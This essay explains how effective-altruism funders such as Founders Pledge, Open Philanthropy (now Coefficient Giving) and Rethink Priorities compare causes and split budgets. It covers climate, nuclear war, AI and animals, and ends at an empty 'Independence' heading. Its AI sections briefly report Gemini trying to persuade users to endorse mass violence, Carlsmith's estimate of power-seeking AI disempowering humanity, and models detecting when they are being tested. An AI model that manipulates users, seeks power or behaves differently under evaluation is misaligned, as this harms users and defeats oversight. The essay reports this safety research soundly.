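Founders Pledge applies the method through its Climate Fund, which is open to any donor. According to Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025), the fund granted $38.8 million in 2025, more than half of its all-time total of $67.5 million.

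Nearly three-fifths of the 2025 total, $22.8 million, went through DEPLOY/US to build up conservative American groups that work on climate and clean energy. Together, these groups had been receiving about $30 million a year, less than a tenth of what some individual left-of-centre groups received. Founders Pledge argued that if only one party supported climate policy, it would keep collapsing whenever power changed hands. The fund also gave $3.5 million to keep a team of innovation advocates together after Breakthrough Energy closed its policy programme, and $5 million to study how Asian coal plants could switch to clean energy sources.

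Another $1 million helped DEPLOY/US coordinate eight conservative groups to defend the Loan Programs Office, part of the US Energy Department that finances new energy technology. Congress kept the office. Founders Pledge counts this as a success, and it may well be one, but nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the grant.

Earlier grants raise the same difficulty. Founders Pledge gave the Clean Air Task Force $850,000 after the 2020 election, and the 2021 infrastructure law included $30 billion for clean energy provisions that the task force had championed. If the grant was responsible for just one ten-thousandth of that money, it moved $3 million. Even a share that small makes the grant look good, but no one can measure it.

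In 2022, Founders Pledge promised a rigorous retrospective on these grants. In 2023, it acknowledged a backlog in publishing its grant evaluations, which it blamed on a staff shortage. The 2025 report lists outcomes but doesn't compare them with forecasts made before the grants. Such comparisons would be the best test of the multipliers, and would ideally include rejected projects that found money elsewhere.

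In 2021 Ackva and colleagues warned that the favourable politics of the time might not last, and this broad prediction held up well. Founders Pledge began supporting conservative groups in 2023, before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. This supports the team's political judgment, but it is little help in deciding whether an advocacy multiplier should be 5 or 20.

### Objections and replies

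Advocacy may achieve nothing, or provoke opponents into organizing. Ackva and colleagues reply that a one-in-two chance of avoiding 30 tonnes of emissions is better than avoiding 10 for certain, and that seemingly certain options such as carbon offsets often disappoint. They take the risk of provoking opponents more seriously, and look for advocates with a good record who work on neglected solutions.

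A critic could also say that the search for bias can itself be biased. Researchers who like nuclear power, for example, can always attribute its lack of funding to prejudice. Founders Pledge tries to call an option neglected only when several kinds of evidence agree, but it still has to decide which experts to believe.

Multiplication also compounds exaggeration. If a researcher's estimates of seven factors are each twice as high as they should be, the product is 128 times too high. Some of this error cancels out in comparisons if the researcher is equally generous to every option, but not if they are more generous to their favourite projects. Founders Pledge itself advises donors to treat most claims to have found the best climate charity as false positives.

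For a donor choosing between causes, the more important limitation is that most of the uncertainty that cancels out between two climate charities does not cancel out between a climate charity and a malaria charity. In 2021 Ackva and colleagues thought that a typical advocacy project might avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for anywhere from $0.001 to $10. Suppose that avoiding 5,000 tonnes saves one life. Saving a life would then cost between $5 and $50,000, compared with $3,000 to $5,000 for bed nets. Founders Pledge can be right about which climate project is better and still not know whether either is better than nets. It accepts this limit because its climate team takes the donor's interest in climate as given.

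### Nuclear war

Christian Ruhl, who co-led Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund until 2026, applied the method to a field with even less evidence. *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* starts with the size of the disaster. If a terrorist's nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war would kill a billion, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much as preventing the bombing, all else being equal. But terrorism might be much more likely, so Ruhl also wants donors to consider which conflicts are most probable. He concludes that donors should concentrate on the great powers.

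Beyond this, the comparisons get harder because nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and experts disagree about basic questions, such as whether a promise not to use them first makes war less likely. Ruhl therefore narrows the choice by looking at which projects are neglected. He divides them into those that try to prevent the first nuclear strike ("left of boom") and those that try to limit the damage afterwards ("right of boom"), for example by keeping hotlines working or planning how to end a war. From a database of grants, he calculated that the second group received at most a thirtieth of the money. He told 80,000 Hours that the whole field could expect about $32 million a year after its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation, withdrew; a thirtieth of that is about $1 million.

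Ruhl considers several reasons for the gap. Some donors object to nuclear weapons in principle and want to abolish them rather than plan how to manage a war. Others associate such planning with Cold War hawks, and still others think any nuclear war would escalate no matter what anyone did. Ruhl replies that nobody knows whether escalation is inevitable, and that limiting a war could even be easier than preventing one.

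A more worrying objection is that talk of limited nuclear war might make leaders more willing to start one. A reader on the EA Forum thought Founders Pledge was doing more harm than good by encouraging the idea. If that is right, the neglect of this work is no longer a reason to fund it. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* still recommends these projects, along with policy advocacy and a mix of approaches that don't all fail under the same conditions.

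The fund has acted on this advice. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists $400,000 for research on ending a nuclear war once it has begun, a project that grew out of Ruhl's work. Founders Pledge also helped set up a consortium of nuclear funders, which received nearly 500 applications in its first round and chose twelve projects to share $5.44 million.

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, used to recommend the fund because of Founders Pledge's reputation. It stopped when it limited its recommendations to those made by evaluators it had investigated, so the change does not reflect a judgment about the grants.

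### Artificial intelligence

Founders Pledge's advice on AI dates from a 2024 guide by Tom Barnes, who had just worked on AI policy in the British government and came away thinking that governments were unprepared. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* sets out four priorities, and Founders Pledge recommended one organization for each: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for making the world more resilient, the Institute for Law and AI for improving governments' abilities, the Effective Institutions Project for coordinating the major players, and FAR.AI for technical safety research. The resilience work includes contingency plans and ways to shut down dangerous systems, which would matter most if prevention failed. The same reasoning led Ruhl to right-of-boom projects.

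Readers disputed the guide's account of the problem. Barnes had argued that companies race because society bears the harm from their mistakes. One reader replied that extinction would kill the developers too, so the main danger is that nobody can foresee what AI will do. The two views lead to different projects. A tax or regulation would help if companies are leaving others to bear the harm, but research is needed if the main problem is unpredictability.

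In 2025 the fund mostly supported diplomacy and expertise. Eight of its ten grants, worth about $1.39 million of the year's $1.68 million, dealt wholly or partly with AI. That includes the $400,000 for research on ending a nuclear war, which also covers the possible effects of advanced AI agents. The largest grant mainly about AI, $250,000, paid for talks between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies make many of the chips and machines that advanced AI requires. Founders Pledge reasoned that rules for AI would need these countries to cooperate and that they had no permanent forum for doing so.

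The emphasis moved to testing in 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth about $1.16 million, of which $200,000 came from Founders Pledge's community and the rest from the fund:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for the EU AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organizations |
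| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests for the same office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results |

Founders Pledge argued that regulators were gaining the authority to oversee the most advanced models but lacked the means to test them properly. The money for manipulation tests was urgent because the EU AI Office was due to receive its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, and Google then reduced this behaviour by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge also worried that governments might dismantle their testing bodies, or that safety groups would duplicate one another's work.

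Like the climate multipliers, these arguments are that a small grant influences a government, few others are funding the work, and the timing matters. But Founders Pledge gives no multipliers for the five grants and doesn't estimate how much they reduce risk. It also doesn't explain why testing for manipulation deserved more than, say, technical work on controlling AI systems.

There is good reason to be wary of multipliers in AI risk, because they enlarge harm as well as good. Founders Pledge's climate team places its own field between global health, where trials are possible, and AI risk, where people are unsure whether many projects do good or harm. A model test, for example, could do harm by reassuring regulators about a system that is dangerous in ways the test misses. Suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing one unit of good and a 45% chance of doing one unit of harm, so its expected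 value is 0.1. An advocacy multiplier of 10 raises this to 1. If the true chances are the other way round, the multiplied expected value is −1.

In October 2026 the fund granted another $100,000 for talks on how AI affects nuclear risks, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. It still spends far less than the Climate Fund, which granted about 23 times as much in 2025. Much of that difference comes from donors, who gave $55 million to the Climate Fund that year and $8.3 million to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. When a reader asked whether donors who expect advanced AI soon should favour different climate projects, Ackva replied that this expectation should mainly lead them to work on AI risk.

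## How funders' own research teams divide money between causes

Unlike Founders Pledge's climate team, the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could not start from the donor's choice of cause, because Moskovitz and Tuna had billions of dollars to give and had not committed to a single cause. After choosing several focus areas, the staff had to advise on how much money each should get. They settled on a two-level procedure. The funders first divide the money between worldviews, which have no common unit for measuring good. The staff then take on the simpler problem of dividing money within each worldview, where they try to move it between causes until the last dollar does equal good in all of them.

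### Equal good from the last dollar

Suppose a funder has $100 million for two health causes. Cause A saves 4,000 × √x lives if it gets x million dollars, and cause B saves 2,000 × √y lives if it gets y million. Returns diminish in both, because four times the money saves only twice as many lives.

| Money for A | Money for B | Lives per extra $1 million in A | Lives per extra $1 million in B | Total lives saved |
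|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 283 | 141 | 42,426 |
| $80 million | $20 million | 224 | 224 | 44,721 |
| $90 million | $10 million | 211 | 316 | 44,272 |

From an even split, moving $1 million from B to A saves about 140 more lives. Each further move gains less, and the gain reaches zero at $80 million for A and $20 million for B. The lives saved per extra million are the slopes of the two curves, 2,000 ÷ √x and 1,000 ÷ √y. These are equal when √x is twice √y, so A's budget is four times B's. Giving everything to A would save only 40,000 lives, fewer than an even split.

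If the budget doubles to $200 million, the best split is still four to one, but saving one more life costs $6,325 instead of $4,472. A funder that sets a minimum standard for grants should therefore lower it when its budget grows.

In its January 2018 plans, Open Philanthropy preferred to keep each cause's budget fairly stable from year to year, because specialists need to plan and know far more about their own grants than about anyone else's.

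### One unit for deaths, illness and income

Comparing last dollars requires a common unit. For work that helps people now, the staff measure everything against an extra dollar for someone with an income of $50,000 a year, roughly the American average when they devised the method. They assume that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to everyone, which gives:

**value = $50,000 × number of people × ln(1 + proportional rise in income) × years**

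Doubling one person's income for a year is worth $50,000 × ln(2), or about $35,000, whether the person is rich or poor. A dollar is worth about $100 to someone who lives on $500 a year, because it is a hundred times larger relative to their income than it is for someone who lives on $50,000.

The staff measure illness and death in disability-adjusted life years, which count each year of an illness as the loss of a fraction of a healthy year, such as 0.113 for severe malaria. They value a healthy year at $100,000, about three times as much as doubling someone's income for a year. Most of the studies they consulted implied that people would give up between half and ten times their annual income for another healthy year. A value nearer the top of that range would favour bed nets over cash. In 2024 the staff suspected that their figure was too low.

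Funders' research teams judge a grant by dividing its value by its cost. Suppose $1 million of lobbying has a 30% chance of winning a rule against lead in spices. The rule would save 20,000 years of healthy life and raise a million people's incomes by 1% for four years. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the health gain is worth $2 billion, and the income gain is worth about the same. A 30% chance of gaining $4 billion is worth $1.2 billion, so the grant returns 1,200 times its cost, or "1,200x".

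The staff compare this figure with a bar, their estimate of what their last dollar could achieve elsewhere. Before 2019 the bar was 100x, about the value of giving cash to very poor people. Open Philanthropy raised it to roughly 1,000x because GiveWell kept finding charities that looked 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash. The bar was 1,100x to 1,200x in July 2022, and *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations* reports that it later rose to slightly over 2,000x, which means saving a year of healthy life for about $50.

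In 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered the bar for this work to about 1,000x because it expects far more money from new donors and wants good charities to grow in time to use it. It admits the money may never arrive, because it depends on the price of very volatile assets. The lobbying grant above, which would have failed in 2025, would now pass. In the two-cause example, the budget would have to quadruple before the value of the last dollar halved.

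Open Philanthropy's funding bars from different years are hard to compare because the dollar value it assigns to a healthy year of life has also changed. In a 2021 explanation, it valued a healthy year at $50,000, so a charity that saved one for $50 scored 1,000x. If a healthy year is valued at $100,000, the same charity scores 2,000x.

These calculations often contain dozens of assumptions, and the staff don't rely on them alone. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) lists an organization's leadership and track record among the factors that are hard to model but still affect the decision.

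### Why worldviews have no common unit

The same method causes problems when the funder also considers chickens. Suppose the funder thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts 1% as much as a person and that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is then worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people.

The calculation can also be done in chicken lives. On the first view a person is worth 100 chickens, and on the second an unlimited number, represented here by a billion. The average is about 500 million chickens per person, so helping one person is better than helping 300,000 chickens. The funder's beliefs are the same in both calculations, and only the unit has changed. Open Philanthropy found the calculation in human lives more intuitive but knew of no principle that justified choosing it.

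People can also disagree about method. Someone may ignore animals because they distrust any explicit guess at a chicken's moral weight. Averaging several such guesses settles the disagreement by the method this person rejects. The same problem arises for people who distrust speculation about the far future, because an expected-value calculation that includes trillions of future people will usually favour the future, however little credence the funder gives to that speculation.

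Open Philanthropy proposed separate "buckets" of money, each with its own standards. In 2018 it had three main worldviews in mind, which focused on the long-term future, people in the near term, and both people and animals in the near term. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes the same three. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview.

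No formula sets the size of the buckets. Under the 2018 plan, staff would write down their preferred split and compare their reasons, and the funders would make the final decision. They were to consider four things:

- **Credence.** A more plausible worldview should get more money.
- **Stakes.** A worldview with 20% credence might deserve more than its share if its best projects would do 1,000 times as much good, supposing it is correct.
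- **Fair deals.** People with different worldviews might have agreed in advance to send more money wherever opportunities turned out to be unusually good.
- **Practical needs.** The staff wanted some work with visible results, and about 10% of the money for "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations.

The plan was to give at least half of all the money to the long-term future, and AI was one of the main reasons. If transformative AI was coming, the present was an unusually good time to influence the future, so a fair deal between worldviews would give more money to the long-term future. Estimates of when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be could therefore change the split between worldviews as well as the budget for AI.

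### Arguments for dividing the money

Even if good could be measured in the same unit across worldviews, diminishing returns could be a reason to support several of them. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others. He guesses that in causes like AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times the money would achieve only twice as much. If a tenth of the money does 1 unit of good in each of the other nine worldviews, it does 5 in the best one, so splitting the money equally achieves 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting it all into the best worldview achieves 2 × 5 = 10.

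With these numbers, concentrating the money is better once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for splitting the money fails when the gap is very large. He estimated that campaigns for hens did 100 to 1,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets, even if a year of human life counts 10 to 100 times as much as a year of a hen's. That gap is well past the point where the argument fails, so diminishing returns alone can't justify an even split between hens and people.

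In his other main argument, Karnofsky treats the worldviews as belonging to different people, who must agree on how to spend a fortune before they know which of them will get it. Suppose ten people each care about a different cause and have an equal chance of getting the money. If the winner spends it all on their own cause, that cause gets 2 units of good, so each person can expect only 0.2 units for theirs. If the winner divides the money equally, every cause gets 1 unit, so all ten should prefer equal division. Like Tomasik's case for compromise, this argument depends on diminishing returns. It also requires the funder to honour a hypothetical agreement.

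Open Philanthropy imagines a funder that values a year of a chicken's life at 0.5% of a year of a person's. Each dollar it spends on hens improves 1,000 chicken-years, which is worth five human years, or 2,500 times what a top health charity achieves. The funder then gets a chance to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, perhaps by treating a rare disease. This would do 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the health charity, but less than half as much as the work on hens. A funder that judged every cause on a single scale would have to refuse. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for accepting, and called this the "outlier opportunities" principle.

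Funders also have good practical reasons to keep a programme in each field. A funder that already has staff in several fields can change direction quickly if its views change, and can advise donors who disagree with it. Grants with visible results teach the staff things they can't learn from work on rare catastrophes. But a small programme would provide most of the benefit.

### Objections from trade and from animals

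In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) objects to giving each cause a fixed sum every year. Suppose that $1 million would save 300 lives or give hens a million years outside cages this year, and would save 200 lives or give hens two million years outside cages next year. If the animal programme lends the health programme $1 million this year and gets it back next year, the two programmes together save 100 more lives and give hens a million more years outside cages than they would with fixed budgets.

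A funder can avoid this loss without deciding what a hen is worth. The 2018 plan allowed each bucket to save money for better years and mentioned trades between buckets. Sempere regards such trades as a makeshift fix, because the terms would depend on who bargains harder, and would prefer the funder to estimate relative values directly. Sempere put the cost of better estimates at under $10 million, which is tiny for a foundation with tens of billions, but conceded that estimates for speculative long-term work were still very rudimentary. If the funder has no settled view of what a hen is worth, researchers can't discover one by studying its past grants.

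The separate buckets matter most for animals. In 2023 a critic on the EA Forum argued that the best animal work was about 1,000 times as cost-effective as the best health charities. Emily Oehlsen, who then led the global health and wellbeing grants and is now Coefficient Giving's president, replied that her team put the gap within a factor of ten. Her team used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities. It also expected the next grant for farm animals to do about a fifth as much good per dollar as the average past campaign, because the best opportunities were gone.

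Oehlsen considered a factor of ten within the margin of error. She was also unsure whether her team should try to equalize returns between animals and people at all. But within the health portfolio, a tenfold gap would be a strong reason to move money. If two causes had square-root returns and a tenfold gap at an even split, equalizing the returns on the last dollar spent on each would give the better cause 99% of the budget. How much money goes to animals therefore depends far more on whether the funder compares them with people than on further study of either.

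Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach won't do the most good by any single standard. It also says it might change that approach if one worldview came to look overwhelmingly better.

### Forecasting AI to set a budget

Open Philanthropy's researchers wrote long reports on questions about AI that could change how it divided money between causes, and published them so that outsiders could criticize them. They called this research "worldview investigations".

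Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computing power of a human brain, to guess how much computation training such a system would take, then projected when someone could afford it. According to the wiki page *Open Philanthropy*, the original estimate was about 2050, and an update moved it to about 2040. Tom Davidson assessed whether AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it ever had, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter.

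Joseph Carlsmith estimated the danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He broke a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
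| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Readers can see which step they disagree with, but splitting an event into many steps can lower the final estimate. Six steps that each seem 90% likely multiply to 53%, and few people feel comfortable assigning 99% to a step. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

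Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report and give their own probabilities for the steps. Their overall probabilities ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. The reviews clarified the disagreements but did little to narrow them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest on AI, with a first prize of $50,000, to find arguments that might change its views.

Such a range makes a large difference to a budget. Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today. At a 5% risk, the expected loss is 400 million lives, so removing a thousandth of the risk saves 400,000 lives in expectation. If bed nets save a life for $5,000, that is worth as much as $2 billion spent on bed nets. The equivalent is $200 million at 0.5% and $20 billion at 50%. These figures leave out future generations, so a high enough estimate could justify a large AI budget even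 for a funder who cares only about people alive today. The funder would still need to know how much money it takes to remove a thousandth of the risk, which the six steps don't estimate.

The timeline forecasts now look too slow, although 2040 and 2050 are still in the future. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted events much better than he had. At the start of each of the last few years, he had half expected progress to slow down. New models were also reaching benchmarks faster than most expert forecasters had predicted. Later in 2026, the leader of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants thought that transformative AI might arrive within a few years.

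Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". He had been sceptical of them, which makes his view more persuasive, but he now runs the organization that made them. Events have supported the prediction that AI would become powerful and hard to control, but that doesn't show whether the grants made AI safer.

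Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all left in 2025. Berger was sorry to lose them but thought a good theoretical paper was still far from a plan for spending money. He said that rebuilding an AI research team that could turn theory into such plans might be a priority for 2026.

### AI's share of the money

Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The total is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and commitments in August alone slightly exceeded those for all of 2025.

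Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so AI got about a third. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give $2 billion in 2026, which would bring AI's share to about half. These shares are rough because some commitments cover several years. For example, Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three. Outsiders can't easily check the totals, since *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could count only the grants that Coefficient Giving makes public.

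AI and biosecurity together received about 40% of the money in 2025, less than the half that Open Philanthropy planned in 2018 to allocate to the long-term future. On current figures, they will receive well over half in 2026. Global health and farm animal welfare are also getting more money this year, so the change in shares has not required cuts elsewhere.

In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but within months it was on course to almost triple. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more because advanced AI may arrive soon, many new donors may appear, and organizations need time to grow. The increase doesn't seem to follow from a new calculation of how much each worldview deserves. Approvals have also become simpler, and a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. Staff approved $10 million for an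 institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after their first conversation about it. Faster approvals are useful if advanced AI is coming soon, but they leave fewer chances to catch a mistake.

Some of the expected donors will have made their money at AI companies. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of executives at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, though Berger denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient Giving's judgments about AI companies will need particular scrutiny if it comes to rely on the wealth of those companies' employees.

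Berger also thinks comparing last dollars has its limits. Many of his organization's best grants went to projects that didn't exist until its staff found a founder or helped set them up. Others began as small bets on someone else's idea, such as a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer programme that students were running as a side project. That programme became MATS, which now trains around 100 AI safety researchers at a time. In the example with two health causes, B's first million dollars saves 2,000 lives and its last million saves about 224, so creating a new cause can be worth much more than adjusting the budgets of old ones. The AI team's scarcest resource is now staff time, so it should consider how much good a grantmaker can do in an hour as well as how much a dollar can do.

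Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has an easier version of the problem because it works mostly on catastrophic risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Its donors have usually chosen a worldview before its researchers compare grants. The researchers can therefore judge each grant by how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe, without weighing it against grants for animal welfare or global health. But they have no equivalent of $100,000 for a year of healthy life, and no trials showing how much an AI safety grant reduces the risk. Donors who give to a single Coefficient Giving fund have also chosen between worldviews themselves.

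## Rethink Priorities: research done to commission

Rethink Priorities works for dozens of funders, while Coefficient Giving's researchers work for one. Most of Rethink Priorities' clients have already chosen a cause when they ask for help. This is awkward because Davis and Wildeford founded the organization in 2018 out of concern that too few groups were comparing donors' options. They have had to pay for comparisons between causes mostly with money from outside these commissions.

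The organization began with its two founders and roughly tripled in size in 2022. *Rethink Priorities’ 2023 Summary, 2024 Strategy, and Funding Gaps* (Greig, 2023) reports 72 permanent staff, about $11.4 million of spending and about 160 pieces of research for 2023. Animal welfare received 29% of resources, AI 23%, and global health and development 16%. Davis and colleagues counted 180 outputs and 84 clients in 2025, and set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026.

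These figures overstate how much the budget has shrunk, because the 2026 figure leaves out an AI policy institute that is becoming independent. In 2023, a third of the spending went to AI work and a related team working on existential risk, and everything else cost about $7.6 million. Neither budget includes the outside projects that Rethink Priorities hosts, which spent another $5.1 million in 2023. Its tax filing for that year, summarized in ProPublica's *Rethink Priorities*, shows expenses of $14.3 million. That matches neither $11.4 million nor the combined $16.5 million, so the filing and the annual report must include different expenses.

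### From a question to a grant

Davis and Wildeford later said their biggest early mistake was publishing research without a plan for reaching decision-makers. Commissioned research avoids this problem because someone is waiting for the answer.

Rethink Priorities' *Our research process* describes how the global health team handles a commissioned project. The client sends a brief with its questions. In the first week, the researchers discuss the brief with the client, contact experts, and hold a "premortem" to work out what might go wrong. They send a first draft after about three weeks and a final draft after about five. Managers review each draft, and the researchers discuss it with the client. An average project took 60% of two researchers' time for five weeks, or six weeks of one person's work.

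GiveWell pays for large distributions of mosquito nets, and some people use the nets for fishing. The fine mesh catches young fish, so GiveWell wanted to know how common the practice was and whether it could deplete the fish that poor families eat. Rethink Priorities' *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries*, a small commission from April 2024, took 16 hours of research. It did not cover the insecticide on the nets or the welfare of the fish.

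GiveWell already knew the main survey of the practice. The researchers checked the 67 papers that had cited it and found only one with new figures on how often people fish with nets. In that study, 27% of fishers in six Mozambican villages used mosquito nets. Other searches turned up a Kenyan report with a figure of 3% and a study of lakeside villages in Benin with a figure of 66%. The researchers then spent twenty minutes on a rough estimate for the whole of Africa, where about 10.5 million of 1.2 billion people fished:

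**share of people fishing with mosquito nets = (10.5 million ÷ 1.2 billion) × 66% ≈ 0.6%**

They had used the highest of their three survey figures, which pushes the estimate up, but they also suspected that official counts missed many fishers. They thought the true share could be as high as 5%.

Nobody had measured whether the nets deplete fish stocks, so the researchers spent about three hours reasoning from basic facts. The holes in a mosquito net are about 2 millimetres wide, compared with 5 to 8 millimetres for most nets in a survey of Lake Victoria. A locally made panel of fishing net there costs about $26, so a free mosquito net might let poor families start fishing. But scientists disagree about whether catching young fish does lasting damage, since most young fish die anyway. The researchers told GiveWell that this was their largest uncertainty and named experts to ask. They also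 suggested adding a question about fishing to the surveys that GiveWell's partners already run.

GiveWell then investigated further, partly because of public criticism and partly because it was planning large grants for nets in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In GiveWell's *Analysis of Harms from Fishing with Insecticide-Treated Nets* (2025), its staff combined the three surveys from Rethink Priorities with six others and guessed that 25% of fishers use distributed nets. They built their own model of a campaign for a million people, and ran it both for an average area and for a "hot spot" where every fisher uses the nets:

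| | Average area | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in fish stocks | About 2% | 35% |
| Harm, in equivalent child deaths | 2 | 182 |
| Benefit, in equivalent child deaths prevented | 882 | 529 |
| Loss of cost-effectiveness | Under 1% | About 60% |

The benefit is smaller in a hot spot because families there stop sleeping under their nets sooner. GiveWell thinks that hot spots make up less than 1% of the areas it serves, and that nets do more good than harm even there. It plans to ask its partners about likely hot spots before future campaigns. In December 2024, while this work was under way, it recommended a $96 million grant for nets in four countries, according to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2025).

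The commission almost certainly did not change that grant. GiveWell had averaged the surveys of fishers, averaged the result with surveys of fishing gear, and cut the answer by just over a quarter because researchers tend to study places where the practice is common. Without the three surveys from Rethink Priorities, the same method gives about 28% instead of 25%, and the harm is still only two or three deaths. GiveWell did get a quick check on a potentially serious worry and a clear account of what nobody knew.

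### Who pays for which questions

The organization's income comes in three main forms, which pay for different kinds of question.

| Income | Who chooses the question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions | The client | Fishing with mosquito nets; malaria in pregnancy |
| Restricted grants and gifts | The researchers, within a cause or project that the donor picks | $915,000 for work on invertebrates to the end of 2026 |
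| Unrestricted donations | Rethink Priorities | Moral weights; early work on digital consciousness; the first model comparing causes |

Commissions cover their own costs but leave little time for other work. The global health team spends only 5–10% of its time on questions it chooses itself and wants to raise this to 20%. Many clients also let the researchers publish a report but don't pay for the extra work of preparing it for publication. In a fundraising appeal from Rethink Priorities (2023), Wildeford put that cost at $1,000 to $10,000 per report.

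He also explained that individual donors, rather than institutions, had paid for what the organization considers its most innovative research. Large funders often wait until an idea is well developed, and the early work on moral weights and comparing causes had no institutional support.

A comparison between causes is hard to sell to a client that has already chosen one. A foundation's malaria team can act on advice about which bed nets to buy. If the researchers concluded that campaigns for hens would do more good, the team would have no authority to move the money and might regret commissioning the research. The fishing report is a mild example. Rethink Priorities has studied fish and shrimp welfare for years, but its researchers left fish welfare out of a report about increased fishing because the client was buying bed nets to protect children.

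Even funders that are open to changing causes may not pay for a comparison. If one costs $200,000 and ten funders would each get $50,000 worth of better decisions from it, the work is worth $500,000 in total, but no single funder has reason to buy it. Each can also wait for another to pay and then read the published version. Wildeford described much of the organization's research as a public good of this kind.

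Some clients do buy comparisons between causes, usually within limits. Open Philanthropy paid $418,500 for research to help it choose new focus areas within global health and wellbeing. In 2025, Rethink Priorities' global health team began comparing climate projects with health projects, in a study it designed with an individual philanthropist who could act on either answer. But Davis and colleagues asked donors for $825,000 to expand their work on comparing causes in 2026.

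### Research on AI

Most of the organization's early AI research has moved to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which grew out of an internal team in 2023 and was due to become fully independent in 2026. The institute advises governments and AI companies on near-term decisions about subjects such as American regulation and the control of computing power. Its researchers assume that AI is important and ask what policymakers should do about it, so a donor can't use their work to decide whether to fund work on AI or malaria. Davis said that both organizations expected to achieve more separately, partly because the institute needed different administrative support.

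He wanted a new AI Strategy team to take on questions outside Washington policy. The team is meant to look for gaps in AI safety work, for example by asking which tests of AI systems are most needed, and to help start projects that fill them. In November 2025 it had barely begun and had no findings to report. It had spent about $25,000 that year, had not yet hired its core staff, and was seeking $270,000 for two researchers or $525,000 for four.

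The AI Cognition Initiative studies AI systems themselves. Its Digital Consciousness Model combines several theories of consciousness to assess whether a system might have experiences that matter morally. Suppose a researcher gives equal credence to two theories. Under the first, consciousness requires a living body, so a chatbot has no chance of being conscious. Under the second, it requires a certain way of sharing information, and the researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has it. The combined probability is 10%. Someone with 90% credence in the first theory would get 2% from the same facts.

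A model like this makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it can't settle which theory is right. New York University held a workshop on the model in 2025, and the team planned to publish the model in early 2026. The researchers also produced what they describe as the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. A donor needs to estimate both the chance that such systems are conscious and their number, since a small chance could matter a great deal if there were billions of them.

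The initiative is also trying to measure how AI systems treat risk, such as whether they prefer a guaranteed gain to a gamble with a higher expected value, and whether their preferences change when they deal with more risk-seeking AI agents. In a separate survey, the organization found that Americans were cautious about AI and favoured federal regulation, but thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause human extinction.

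Rethink Priorities also provides hiring, payroll and legal status to outside groups for a fee. These groups expected to spend $7.7 million in 2025, more than Rethink Priorities' own core budget for the following year. Several of them work on AI safety. Apollo Research found that AI models often detect when someone is testing them, and Truthful AI worked on emergent misalignment, the effect seen in the insecure-code experiments. The groups deserve the credit for these findings, since Rethink Priorities supports them but does not direct them.

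### Independence

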